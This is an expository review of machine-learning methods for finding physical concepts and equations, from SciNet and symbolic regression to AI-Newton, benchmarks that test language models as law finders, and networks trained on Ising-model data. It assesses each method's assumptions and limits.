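Iten and colleagues encourage the latent variables to be independent by adding a penalty to the prediction error. For each latent variable, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from the bell curve with that mean and spread. The penalty per variable is (β/2)(μ² + σ² − ln σ²), where β sets its strength. It is lowest when μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every observation, which makes the draw pure noise. A latent variable therefore stays informative only if it improves the answers enough to offset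 the penalty, and superfluous ones turn into noise. Iten and colleagues show that the average penalty is also an upper limit on how strongly the variables depend on one another, so reducing it favours independence. Locatello and colleagues proved that independence alone cannot identify the true variables, so any success also depends on the kinds of function that networks tend to learn.

### A pendulum, a collision and qubits

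The first test used a damped pendulum, whose swings shrink over time. The encoder received 50 positions from the first five seconds, and the question was a time, up to ten seconds, at which SciNet had to predict the position. Iten and colleagues varied the spring constant and the damping factor independently and kept the mass, starting amplitude and phase fixed. After training on 95,000 examples, SciNet's predictions had an error below 2% of the starting amplitude. Of the three latent variables they gave it, one rose almost linearly with the damping factor, another with the spring constant, and the third stayed close to zero.

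The match is good, but it does not show which concept the second variable represents. Iten and colleagues call it the frequency in one place and the spring constant in another. With weak damping, the frequency grows roughly as the square root of the spring constant. Over the simulated range of spring constants, from 5 to 10, the square root departs from a straight line by only about 4% of its total change, so a nearly straight plot is compatible with both.

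In the second test, a free particle hits a particle that is fixed to a rod and rotates about a centre. The encoder received five timed positions of each particle before the collision, with added noise. As its question, the network received a later time and five positions of the free particle after the collision, and it predicted the rotating particle's position at that time. The error was below 4% of the rod's length, and the single latent variable followed the total angular momentum, which the collision conserves.

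The setup largely determined this outcome. Iten and colleagues allowed the network one latent variable and set β to zero, which removed the independence penalty. Once the free particle's later path is known, the answer depends on the earlier data only through the total angular momentum, so any single smooth number that answers the questions has to be a function of it. They also fixed both masses at one kilogram and the rod at one metre. The angular momentum is then numerically equal to the rod's angular velocity minus one component of the free particle's velocity, so the data could not show that mass belongs in the formula.

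The quantum test comes closest to a discovery because the researchers left the number of variables open. A qubit is the simplest quantum system. Any measurement on it has two possible outcomes, and its state fixes the probability of each. Describing n qubits in a pure state, meaning one with no uncertainty beyond what quantum mechanics requires, takes 2 × 2ⁿ − 2 real numbers, which is two for one qubit and six for two. The encoder received the outcome probabilities of a fixed set of random measurements, ten for one qubit and thirty for two, and the decoder had to predict the probability for a different measurement. Iten and colleagues trained networks with up to five latent variables for one qubit and up to nine for two. They trained each design three times and kept the best run.

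The error fell until the networks had two variables for one qubit or six for two qubits, then roughly levelled off. It fell slightly further with a third variable for the single qubit, which the researchers attribute to its state space being a sphere. A network computes a continuous function, and no continuous function can map a whole sphere to two variables while keeping every point distinct, just as longitude has to jump from 360 degrees to zero somewhere. They think the same probably applies in going from six to seven variables for two qubits. When the encoder's measurements were too limited to determine the state, the error stayed high however many variables the network had, so the error curves also show when the data are incomplete. The curves show how many variables are needed but not what they represent, and the jump makes individual variables hard to interpret.

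### The Sun and Mars

The best-known test concerns the solar system. Iten and colleagues simulated 3,665 weekly observations of the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, measured against the fixed stars. The observations covered Copernicus's lifetime, and the researchers trained SciNet to continue the series for 20 weeks and later for 50. The error was below 0.4% of a full circle, or about 1.4 degrees. The two latent variables were linear combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, angles the network had never received.

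For this test, the researchers changed the design so that the encoder produces the latent variables for the starting week only. A further step, which they restricted to adding a learned constant, advances the variables from week to week. The decoder then turns each week's values into the two angles seen from Earth.

The simulated orbits are circular and have constant speed, so as seen from the Sun, Earth advances 6.9 degrees a week and Mars 3.7. As seen from Earth, Mars moves forward by about 5 degrees a week when it is beyond the Sun and backward by about 2.5 when it is opposite the Sun in the sky. The network could only add a fixed amount to each stored value every week, so it could not have stored the angle of Mars as seen from Earth. It could have stored the Sun's angle as seen from Earth. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (Li, Gu and Wu, 2024) gives the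 formula for that angle, which equals Earth's angle as seen from the Sun apart from a sign and a constant.

The restriction also explains why the network found mixtures. If two angles advance steadily, so does any weighted sum of them, and adding a constant works equally well for all such sums. For example, twice Earth's angle plus that of Mars advances 17.5 degrees a week. Iten and colleagues report linear combinations in their main text, although they state in their summary of the test that the network stores the two angles themselves.

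A good part of the discovery therefore depends on combining circular orbits with a constant step. The network still has to find a transformation that makes the motion steady, without being given its formula. Iten and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the network uses angles seen from the Sun when "forced" to find variables that change simply. They defend the restriction as a typical requirement for time-dependent variables in physics. They concede that a general system may have no variables that change so simply, and propose trying increasingly complex update rules until the predictions become accurate.

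In *Physics Insights from Neural Networks*, a commentary published alongside the paper, Krenn found it impressive that the network had switched to a Sun-centred view without being explicitly instructed to. Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis objected in *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* (Nautilus, 2019) that the network extracted two numbers, and people recognised them as angles measured from the Sun. They argued that nothing the network computes rules out the numbers being angles about two different centres.

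SciNet's latent variables also fit an Earth-centred model of the kind used before Copernicus. In this model, a point circles the Earth at the radius of Mars's orbit, advancing 3.7 degrees a week, and Mars circles that point at the radius of Earth's orbit, advancing 6.9 degrees a week. If the orbits are circular and lie in one plane, this model puts Mars in the same direction every week as the Sun-centred model does, and it uses the same two angles. The latent variables therefore cannot distinguish the two models, so SciNet recovered the variables they share but did not recover heliocentrism.

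Marcus and Davis also pointed out that the simulation left out a lot, including the tilt of Mars's orbit. The orbit is tilted by 1.8 degrees, so the planet moves north and south within a strip about 4 degrees wide, and Copernicus had to account for this.

A last caveat, which Iten and colleagues state themselves, is that the variables matched the textbook ones "under the assumption of uncorrelated sampling". Their simulated pendulums combined every spring constant with every damping factor. If stiff springs had usually come with heavy damping, the two textbook quantities would have been correlated, and the penalty would have pushed the network away from them. The assumption fails even for ordinary thermodynamic data, such as measurements of a heated gas.

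### Letting the questions separate the variables

The next design, by members of the same team and a group in Innsbruck, separates parameters according to which questions need them, instead of requiring the parameters to be independent. Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues (2020) argue in *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks* that requiring independence may only reproduce biases in how the data were collected. For a particle with mass m and charge q, for example, the pair m + q and m − q holds the same information as m and q, but a question about the mass alone then requires both numbers instead of one.

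They therefore connect one encoder to several decoders, each of which answers a different kind of question. A filter between the encoder and each decoder adds noise to every latent variable, and training adjusts the amount, with enough noise blocking a variable entirely. Training favors both correct answers and more noise, so each decoder ends up with only the variables it needs to answer its questions.

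One experiment used two charged particles. The encoder received each particle's path after a collision with a reference mass and its path near a reference charge. Two decoders had to choose the angle at which to hit a particle so that it would land in a hole under gravity, which requires knowing the particle's mass. Two others had to roll a particle into a hole while the other particle exerted an electric force on it, which requires knowing the charges as well. Of the three latent variables, one was linear in the first mass, one was linear in the second, and the third resembled the product of the charges. Only the decoders for the electric task received the third variable.

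The product of the charges is the right variable for these questions, because the force between two particles depends on it and not on each charge separately. The individual charges appeared only when Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues gave each particle its own encoder, so that neither encoder had the data to compute the product. The concepts this approach finds therefore depend on the questions asked and on how the researchers divide the data, and both are built-in assumptions.

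The same design also handled two qubits, including mixed states, which take 15 numbers to describe. One decoder answered questions about the first qubit, another about the second, and a third about joint measurements. Each single-qubit decoder used three latent variables, the number needed to describe one qubit. The joint decoder used 15, including the six used by the other two decoders, and all three ignored the remaining five of the 20 available. This separation of each qubit's own properties from the correlations between the qubits is close to the one physicists had already worked out.

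### Learning the equation along with the variables

Li and colleagues removed the assumption that the latent variables advance by a constant. They kept the encoder and decoder but let a third network learn the rate at which the latent variables change, as a function of their current values. This requires only that the latent variables obey some differential equation. To choose the number of latent variables, they trained networks with one to four (or five) and took the smallest number beyond which the error hardly improved.

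In the solar system test, this network again learned two linear combinations of the angles seen from the Sun, and the learned rates were constant. This is better evidence than SciNet's because the design did not exclude the Earth-based angles. The directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth determine where Earth and Mars are on their orbits, and therefore how fast those directions will change, so these angles also obey a differential equation. However, the simulated orbits were still circles.

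| Simulated system | What the network received | Variables found | Error in variables | Error in equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Mars | Angles seen from Earth | 2 | 3% | 10% |
| Body in a gravitational field | Starting distance | 2 | 1% | 3% |
| Quantum particle | Density along a line, potential | 2 | 1% | 1% |
| Particle with spin | Total density along a line, potential | 4 | 2% | 8% |

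The errors are average relative differences from the best-fitting linear combinations of the textbook quantities. For the body in a gravitational field, these are its distance and the rate at which that distance changes. For the quantum particle, they are the wave function and its slope. The square of the wave function gives the density. The network received only the density and the potential, which is the particle's potential energy at each point, so the wave function was hidden from it. The particle with spin has two wave functions, one for each spin direction, and the network received only the sum of their squares.

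All four tests produced mixtures. Li and colleagues kept SciNet's penalty, which is meant to encourage independent latent variables, but removed the random noise because it made training unstable. Without noise, the spread σ no longer affects the answers, so the penalty only keeps the latent variables small, and little remains to separate them. In the gravity test, they removed the penalty too.

The quantities can be separated by assuming that one latent variable is the rate of change of the other, as in any second-order equation. With this assumption, the network gave distance and its rate of change for gravity, and the wave function and its slope for the quantum particle, each up to an affine transformation. For the particle with spin, the same assumption left the four quantities mixed, although the learned equations improved slightly.

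Other researchers have since combined the search for variables with the search for written formulas. *Pixel2Phys* (2026) tries to find both from video, because a poor choice of variables makes the law complicated. Trenta, Massidda and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning*, show that even variables recovered with a guarantee can make the law complicated, since many guarantees fix each variable only up to a smooth stretching of its scale. A ball at constant speed v obeys dx/dt = v, but the cube of its position, y = x³, obeys dy/dt = 3v times y to the power 2/3, which a program looking for a few simple terms would probably miss. Trenta and colleagues add a small network for each variable that looks for a scale on which the equations become short. AI-Newton similarly proposes its own concepts while it searches for formulas.

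### A successor with a guarantee

The most direct successor to SciNet is *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning*, which repeats the oscillator and collision experiments with data from several experimental settings. Its theorem requires r + 2 settings for r hidden quantities, including an unselected background sample. The network learns to identify which setting an observation came from, and each latent variable can affect that prediction only through its value and its square.

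For the damped oscillator, the three selected settings centred on (spring constant, damping factor) pairs of (1, 1), (3.5, 1) and (1, 3.5). Amplitude and phase also varied, unlike in SciNet's simulation, but they varied in the same way in every setting and so did not help distinguish the settings. The learned variables had an average correlation with the true spring constant and damping factor of 0.895 in the selected settings and 0.708 in the background sample. The background figure is more informative because the selected settings form three tight clusters, and a variable can correlate well with the truth there just by separating them.

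The paper also counts the hidden quantities by measuring the number of independent directions in which the log-probabilities of the settings change when the observation changes slightly. Networks with two, three and four latent variables all gave two dominant directions. The method counts only quantities that differ between settings, so it leaves out amplitude and phase.

The guarantee may not cover the oscillator test. The theorem requires the settings to differ in how tightly they constrain each quantity, but the published details list only one spread for the spring constant (0.1) and one for the damping factor (0.2). If all three selected settings share those spreads, one can rescale the two quantities, mix them by a rotation, and fit the data equally well, as with Gaussian sources in independent component analysis.

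In the collision test, the hidden quantities were the angular momentum and the coefficient of restitution, which measures how much the bodies bounce. The correlation was 0.810, with a spread of 0.137 between runs. The settings differed in the rod's angular velocity. The published plots show the learned variable against that velocity, so they do not show whether the variable represents angular momentum or angular velocity. The restitution coefficient also lies between 0 and 1, but the theorem assumes quantities that can take any value.

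The quantum test goes further than SciNet's because it checks whether the learned variable transfers to larger systems. It uses the Schwinger model, a simplified theory of charged particles and an electric field in one dimension of space. The researchers trained the network on simulated chains of 6, 8 and 10 sites and tested it on chains of 12 and 14. The learned variable's correlation with the average electric field was 0.917 and 0.923 on the longer chains, about the same as on the training sizes. However, the two selected settings lay on opposite sides of the model's phase transition, and the field is a fixed sum of measurements that the network received as input. The test covers different sizes of one system, so it does not show that the variable works for a different theory.

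### When nobody knows the answer

All these checks are possible because the researchers know the answer in a simulation. This also lets them choose one latent variable for a collision, or settings that vary exactly the quantities they hope to find. When the answer is unknown, Iten and colleagues suggest using the number of variables, and changing the observations or the latent variables by hand to see what else changes. They expect interpretation to remain hard in complex cases and suggest that symbolic regression could help.

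Members of the Innsbruck group have applied this approach to real measurements. Quantum measurements give random outcomes, so they first had to change the decoder. *Interpretable representation learning of quantum data enabled by probabilistic variational autoencoders* (2025) reports that standard variational autoencoders fail in some regimes and uses a decoder that outputs probabilities instead. De Schoulepnikoff, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering quantum phenomena with Interpretable Machine Learning*, then trained such a network on unlabelled snapshots of an array of Rydberg atoms, which a laser can lift into a highly excited state. Each snapshot records which atoms were excited.

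Two latent variables stayed active. One separated most of the known phases. The other also marked out an unexpected region inside the edge-ordered phase, in which order appears along the edges of the array. In that region, the decoder's probabilities showed order at the corners first, a pattern earlier machine-learning analyses had not identified. To describe it, the researchers trained a symbolic regression, limited to products of pairs of the four corner atoms' states, to separate the new region from the edge-ordered phase. It returned x₁x₄ + 2x₂x₃, where each x is the state of one corner atom.

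The formula was also positive in two other phases, where the whole array is ordered, so the researchers subtracted a measure of order in the rest of the array. They consider corner order physically plausible because order in this experiment is known to start at the boundary, and the boundary affects the corners most. The network found the region without labels, but the researchers decided it was worth explaining, chose which atoms to look at and corrected the formula.

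## Searching data for explicit equations

The formula for corner order described a region that a network had already found, but other programs search for a formula from the start. They take a table of measured quantities, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and return an equation that relates them, whereas SciNet returns latent variables that someone has to interpret.

### Symbolic regression on a gas

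Suppose a researcher measures a dilute gas four times, recording its amount n, temperature T, volume V and pressure P, and wants a formula for P in terms of the other three.

| n (moles) | T (kelvin) | V (litres) | P (kilopascals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 25 | 99.8 |
| 1 | 300 | 50 | 49.9 |
| 1 | 400 | 25 | 133.0 |
| 2 | 300 | 25 | 199.5 |

A symbolic regression program builds candidate formulas from the data columns, some adjustable constants and a few operations, here +, −, × and ÷. It fits each candidate's constants so that the predicted pressures are as close as possible to the measured ones. Many programs then keep the better candidates, alter a piece of one or swap pieces between two, and fit the constants again.

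A formula with enough constants can fit any four measurements, so the program also has to penalise length. It can add a penalty for every symbol to the error, or it can report the best formula of each length. The second option gives a trade-off curve. If every constant, variable and operation adds one to the length, the curve for the gas looks like this:

| Formula for P | Length | Typical error (kilopascals) |
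|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 54 |
| cn | 3 | 30 |
| cn/V | 5 | 15 |
| cnT/V | 7 | less than 0.1 |
| cnT/V + d | 9 | less than 0.1 |

Each extra variable reduces the error until all three are in the formula, and after that making the formula longer barely reduces it further. The researcher therefore picks P = cnT/V. The fitted c is about 8.31 joules per mole per kelvin, which is the constant k multiplied by the number of particles in a mole, so the formula is PV = NkT.

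### From BACON to AI Feynman

One of the first programs of this kind, Pat Langley's BACON, also found the gas law. Langley described it in *Data-driven discovery of physical laws* (1981). BACON varied one quantity at a time and looked for products and ratios that stayed constant. In the first two rows of the gas table, P falls as V rises, so it would try PV and get 2,495 both times. In the third row PV rises to 3,325 along with the temperature, so it would try PV/T, which is 8.31 in all three rows. In the fourth row PV/T and n both double, so PV/(nT) is the same in all four rows.

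Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used evolutionary search in *Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data* (2009), the work behind the program Eureqa. They recovered energy laws from motion-tracking records of real pendulums and oscillators. To exclude trivially constant expressions, such as sin²θ + cos²θ, they also required a formula to predict how the measured variables change relative to one another.

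SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, replaces the open-ended search with a fixed library of possible terms chosen by the researcher. Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published it in 2016 for systems that change over time. The program assumes that the rate of change of each variable is a weighted sum of the terms in the library. It finds the weights by least squares, sets the small ones to zero, refits the rest and repeats until no more terms drop out. The same method works for the gas if P replaces the rate of change. With a library of nT/V, n²/V² and T, the first term gets a weight near 8.31, and the program drops the other two because they contribute almost nothing. SINDy is much faster than a search over all formulas, but it can only use terms from the library, so without nT/V it would return a poor approximation built from the other terms.

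Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark's AI Feynman (2020) simplifies the problem before searching. It uses the units of the variables to rule out impossible combinations, and it trains a neural network on the data to test for properties that allow further simplification. For example, if doubling both n and V leaves the network's predicted pressure unchanged, the program can replace the two variables with their ratio. AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations that Udrescu and Tegmark had taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while Eureqa recovered 71.

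### When rival formulas fit as well

Those equations came with clean data over wide ranges. Suppose instead that a researcher measures one mole of gas at 300 kelvin, only between 24 and 26 litres, with a gauge accurate to 1%. The straight line P = 200 − 4V stays within about 0.25 kilopascals of the true law, P = 2,494/V, while the gauge's error is about 1 kilopascal. At 50 litres the line gives a pressure of zero, but the real pressure is about 50 kilopascals. Here the length penalty, rather than the data, selects the right formula, because 2,494/V has one constant fewer.

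Penalizing long formulas can also lead a program to the wrong equation. The van der Waals equation corrects the ideal gas law for the attraction between molecules and the space they occupy. For a mole of carbon dioxide in 25 litres, it predicts a pressure 0.4% below that of the ideal gas law, so a program working from measurements accurate to 1% would return the shorter formula. In one litre the difference is 10%. The preference for short formulas is an inductive bias, and here it favours an equation that is accurate only at low pressures.

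The same problem occurs with real data. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models for a formula for how the proton's apparent electric charge changes with how hard electrons strike it. The models had 37 measurements from weak to moderate collisions, and Huang and colleagues tested the formulas on stronger ones. GPT-5.4-mini tried six families of formula that all fit the 37 measurements about equally well, but their predictions at the far end of the test range ran from 0.09 to 1.02. The formula it submitted had about 13% more error on the test data than the best published one. Eight of the 14 models tested did at least twice as badly as the published formula.

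### Checking a formula against theory

When several formulas fit the data, background theory can help choose between them. In *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes* (2023), Cornelio and colleagues connected symbolic regression to a theorem-proving program. One of their cases was adsorption, in which gas molecules stick to a solid surface. The amount adsorbed rises with pressure and levels off as the surface fills.

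Irving Langmuir explained this in 1918 with a few assumptions, and AI-Descartes receives them as axioms. The surface has a fixed number of sites, S₀, each either empty or occupied. Molecules land at a rate proportional to the pressure and to the number of empty sites. They leave at a rate proportional to the number of occupied sites, S. At equilibrium the two rates are equal, so aP(S₀ − S) = dS, where a and d are constants. Solving for S gives

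q = S = S₀aP/(aP + d).

Symbolic regression uses no information about adsorption sites. It might return q = P/(0.01P + 0.08), with constants fitted to one surface. The theorem prover then checks whether the axioms imply a formula of this form for some positive constants. They do, with 1/S₀ in place of 0.01 and d/(aS₀) in place of 0.08. The prover could not derive an alternative such as the Freundlich formula, q = KP^m, in which the surface never fills.

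Such a check is only as good as the axioms. Huang and colleagues included a task with 799 measurements of carbon dioxide adsorption, in 42 series that each need their own constants. GPT-5.5 began by fitting several textbook formulas to every series. The average error was 0.35 for Freundlich, 0.26 for Langmuir and 0.11 for a formula by József Tóth, which has one more constant:

q = S₀bP/(1 + (bP)^t)^(1/t).

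When t is 1, the Tóth formula is Langmuir's law. Other values of t describe surfaces whose sites hold molecules with different strengths. An extra constant always helps a formula fit, so the test on series that GPT-5.5 had not seen matters more. After it refitted the three constants to part of each new series, the Tóth formula's error on the rest was about 7% lower than that of the best published formula.

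AI-Descartes would reject Tóth's formula if it worked from Langmuir's axioms, because those axioms assume that every site is identical. The conflict would point to the axiom that fails, but someone would still have to decide whether to trust the data or the theory when choosing which formula to keep. GPT-5.5 chose the best of several formulas that chemists had already written down, so it did not invent anything in this task either.

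### AI-Newton: building concepts from experiments

The programs described so far each look for one formula for one kind of data. In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) describe a program that works through many experiments and reuses what it finds. They gave it 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, including elastic collisions, oscillating springs, projectiles and orbiting bodies, and they added random errors to the measurements.

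AI-Newton starts with the positions of the balls, the distances between them, the lengths of the springs and the time. Its input also identifies which objects are balls and which are springs, and gives the tilt of each plane. It can add, subtract, multiply, divide, raise quantities to whole-number powers and take derivatives, but it starts with no concept of mass, force or energy.

AI-Newton stores each new concept as a definition that applies to a whole type of object. For example, it defines velocity as the rate at which a ball's position changes. Mass cannot be calculated from the path of a freely moving ball, so AI-Newton stores a procedure for measuring it, which is to hang the ball from a particular spring and record how far the spring stretches. Whenever a later experiment involves that ball, the program uses this procedure to find its mass.

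In each trial, AI-Newton picks an experiment and a few concepts. It scores each experiment by adding a reward for recent successes to a bonus of 1/√(1 + N), where N is the number of times it has already chosen that experiment, so the bonus favors experiments it has rarely chosen. It then looks for combinations of the concepts that stay constant or equal zero throughout the experiment, and uses algebra to discard those that follow from simpler ones. A constant combination becomes a new concept. If a law found this way also holds in several other experiments, the program proposes it as a general law.

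When a general law fails in a new experiment, AI-Newton tries to repair it by adding a simple term. For example, total kinetic energy is the same before and after an elastic collision, but it changes when a spring is attached. Adding a term for the stretched spring makes the sum constant again. Two more terms cover gravity near the ground and gravity between distant bodies, and the result is a law of energy conservation for all the experiments. The program reached Newton's second law in a similar way. It can also use general laws to derive equations for complicated systems. The equation for a ball on a tilted plane with a spring attached is too long for a direct search to find, but the program can derive it by substituting the system's details into the second law.

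In runs of up to 1,200 trials, AI-Newton found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average. The laws included energy conservation, the law of gravitation and Newton's second law, which differed from the textbook form by a factor of two.

Fang and colleagues describe AI-Newton's results as discovery "without prior physical knowledge". This is true of the textbook concepts, but the design still has many built-in assumptions. The program assumes that an object can have a fixed property that a standard experiment measures, and that a law takes the form of some quantity being constant or zero. Fang and colleagues also designed a special derivative that gives forces along a surface. AI-Newton found that the mass measured with a hanging spring agrees with the mass measured with an oscillating one. In real physics, this is the deep fact that gravitational and inertial mass are equal, but AI-Newton's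 data came from a simulation of Newtonian mechanics, which has that equality built in.

The simulations also contain only elastic and gravitational forces. If the balls rubbed against the planes, mechanical energy would fall and the objects would warm up. AI-Newton has no temperature measurements to account for the lost mechanical energy, so its conservation law does not cover the situations that make thermodynamics necessary.

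### Language models as law finders

Language models train on textbooks, so they can return a known law without using the data. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, saw signs of this on the Feynman equations. The error in a small model's formulas fell sharply within its first few attempts, which suggests recall, because a real search improves gradually.

Their benchmark has 239 problems. In 111 of them, they rearranged a known equation to solve for an unusual variable, much as one might solve the gas law for N. The other 128 combine known terms with invented ones. For example, the equation for a reaction rate might combine the familiar term −kA, where A is a concentration, with the invented term kA²/(1 + βA⁴). The best system found 31.5% of the rearranged equations. On the equations with invented terms, the best score was 28% in materials science, 11% in chemistry and 10%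 in physics. The tests used three language models that were small or old, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, so the scores do not reflect what current models can do.

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, alter physical laws so that, for instance, gravity weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. They made 324 tasks by placing 108 altered versions of 12 laws in three settings each, from direct measurement of the law's output to a complex system such as an orbit. The language model chooses its own experiments, and its answer counts as correct if the formula has the right form, even if its constants are wrong. GPT-5 scored highest of the 11 models, with 76% overall. It found 90% of the easiest laws under direct measurement but 40% of the hardest in complex systems. Slight noise in the measurements sharply reduced the models' accuracy.

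Four of the 12 laws belong to thermal physics: Fourier's law of heat conduction, a law of heat transfer, the speed of sound in a gas, and the Bose–Einstein distribution, which gives the average number of particles, such as photons, at each energy for a given temperature. Success on these laws would be weak evidence that an agent understands thermodynamics. The real Bose–Einstein distribution follows from counting microstates, but a version with an altered exponent generally does not, so an agent has to treat it as an unknown curve. In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on direct, noiseless versions of the 12 laws, and neither model found the altered Bose–Einstein law in any of 48 runs. But both models are weak by current standards, and GPT-4.1 scored at most 19% overall in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

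Mandve and Fernando's runs also show that a formula can fit well without having the right form. In GPT-4.1's best setup, which included a tool for running code, 67% of its formulas had small errors over the whole test range, but only 43% had the right form. So at least about a quarter of its formulas were accurate but had the wrong form.

The newest NewtonBench scores come from Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), who tested three smaller models in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. Their method makes the model keep a tree of its hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, and review the whole tree before it answers. This raised the score of Muse-Glimmer-30B from 67% to 72% and that of Gemini 3.7 Flash from 38% to 53%. The tree helps most when a model keeps a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 16%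 of runs without the tree and 10% with it. Yu and colleagues also used a chemistry benchmark in which the model has to find how fast an enzyme works at different concentrations, temperatures and acidities. Gemini 3.7 Flash found 90% of those laws with the tree and 88% without.

Huang and colleagues' benchmark, from September 2026, includes stronger models. It has 118 problems from current research, each in two versions. In the first, the model receives real data and tries to beat the best published formula. GPT-6 scored highest of 14 models, averaging 51 on a scale where 50 means a tie with the published formula. One of the clearer improvements came on a thermodynamic task, the efficiency of chillers (machines that cool buildings), where GPT-5.5 scored 81 with a new formula.

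In the second version, the researchers add new terms to a published formula, hide the result in a simulator and let a model run experiments on it. GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42% of tasks, and GPT-4o-mini in none. Recalling the published formula helped models find only that part of the law. On a task based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a liquid absorbs light, all 14 models found the published formula but none found the added terms.

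A better fit is also weak evidence that a formula makes scientific sense. Huang and colleagues scored each formula against physical requirements from the literature. When two models differed in fit on the same task, the one with the better fit had the more valid formula only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. Qwen3.7-Max had the best fit to the data on neutron absorption by gold, but its formula contained a peak absent from the data. Similarly, *EurekaBench* (2026) found that agents approach or surpass human scientists in predictive accuracy but do much worse at drawing scientific insight from their models.

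### What a formula adds, and what it assumes

People can test a formula in ways that nobody planned when collecting the data. For any gas, the rate at which energy changes with volume at fixed temperature equals T times the rate at which pressure rises with temperature, minus P. For PV = NkT the result is zero, so the gas keeps its temperature when it expands into a vacuum. The van der Waals equation gives a positive result, and predicts that a mole of carbon dioxide will cool by about 12 kelvin when it expands from one litre to 25 in this way. A single thermometer reading can therefore refute a formula fitted only to pressure measurements. One could also calculate these slopes from a neural network that predicts pressure, but if the resulting temperature prediction failed, nobody could point to the missing term. For this reason researchers also run symbolic regression on networks' predictions,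 such as the forces that a transformer computes for planets.

Finding a formula still depends on having the right columns in the data. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that NewtonBench supplies the relevant variables for each task, and the gas table likewise supplied the temperature in kelvin. With temperatures in Celsius, the program would have to find cn(T + 273)/V, a longer formula whose extra constant places absolute zero at about −273 °C. A failed search is also hard to interpret. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) notes that well-known discovery systems do not test whether they get stuck because their proposals are weak or because the data do not contain the answer. Its proposed test keeps the law fixed and changes only the measurements, so that the measurements determine the law in one case but not in the other.

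Whether a program can find entropy depends on the mathematical operations it can use. Suppose a program like AI-Newton received the volume V and energy U of a fixed amount of dilute monatomic gas, such as helium, during slow compression in an insulated cylinder. Using only multiplication, it could find that V²U³ stays constant. This quantity orders the gas's states as entropy does, but it is not additive. Entropy is proportional to the logarithm of V²U³, up to an added constant, and AI-Newton's operations do not include logarithms.

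## Networks trained on simulated magnets

Formula-finding programs start from bulk quantities, such as pressure, that someone has already chosen to measure. Physicists have most often tested whether a network can find such quantities in microstates by training it on a simulated magnet, the Ising model.

### The Ising model

The model is a grid of spins, tiny magnets that each point up (+1) or down (−1). Each pair of neighbouring spins contributes −1 to the energy if they agree and +1 if they disagree, so neighbours tend to agree. A square grid has two pairs per spin, so the energy per spin is −2 when all spins agree and about 0 when they point at random. The magnetization is the average of the spins. Its absolute value is 1 for a fully aligned grid and about 0 for a random one.

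A Monte Carlo program generates configurations of the spins at a chosen temperature T, measured in units where the interaction strength is 1. A common version picks a spin at random and flips it if that lowers the energy. If the flip would raise the energy by ΔE, the program makes it only with probability e^(−ΔE/T). Flipping a spin that agrees with all four neighbours raises the energy by 8, so the program accepts that flip 3% of the time at T = 2.27 and 20% at T = 5. After many steps, each configuration of energy E appears with probability proportional to e^(−E/T), which is the Boltzmann distribution.

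Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional model exactly in 1944. On a very large grid, the magnetization is 0.91 at a temperature of 2, 0.78 at 2.2, and zero above 2.27, where thermal disorder destroys the alignment of the spins. The magnetization therefore serves as the order parameter. The specific heat, the rate at which energy rises with temperature, becomes infinite at 2.27. The model is a convenient test because researchers can compare what they find in a network with these exact results.

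### Machines that reproduce thermal averages

Torlai and Melko (2016), in *Learning Thermodynamics with Boltzmann Machines*, trained a network to imitate the Monte Carlo program. The network, a restricted Boltzmann machine, has one visible unit for each spin and a layer of hidden units that are on or off. The weights between the layers define the machine's own energy function, and the probability of each configuration falls exponentially with that energy. Training adjusts the weights until the machine produces each configuration about as often as it occurs in the data.

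Torlai and Melko used a grid of 64 spins and trained a separate machine on 100,000 configurations at each temperature. They had the machines generate new configurations and computed averages from them. Two hidden units were enough to reproduce the magnetization, which depends only on the spins. The energy was harder to reproduce because it also depends on which spins are neighbours, and the data do not include this. Reproducing the specific heat took many more hidden units at the transition than far from it, and the number grew with the size of the grid.

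The machines therefore learned how often each configuration occurs, but none of their units represents specific heat. Torlai and Melko calculated it from the spread of the energies, using the Ising energy formula and the temperature they had set. A machine that matched the Boltzmann distribution exactly would contain one physical quantity, because its own energy function would have to equal E/T, apart from a constant. Data from one temperature cannot separate E from T, because a magnet with interactions twice as strong at twice the temperature produces the same configurations equally often.

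Funai and Giataganas (2018), in *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning*, studied what happens when such a machine repeatedly processes its own output. They trained it on grids of 100 spins at many temperatures and magnetic fields. They then used a second network, trained on the same configurations labelled with temperature and field, to estimate which temperature the output resembled. When they trained a machine only on configurations without a magnetic field, its output settled near a temperature of 2.4, close to the transition. With a field, which removes the transition, the output settled near the temperature at which the specific heat is greatest.

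The results with a field came from machines with 9 or 16 hidden units. With 25 or more, the output drifted towards high temperatures and looked like noise, which Funai and Giataganas attribute to overlearning. The machine trained without a field had 81 hidden units, and they cite earlier work in which overlearning without a field began only above 100 units. The temperature came from the labels, so the machines did not discover it.

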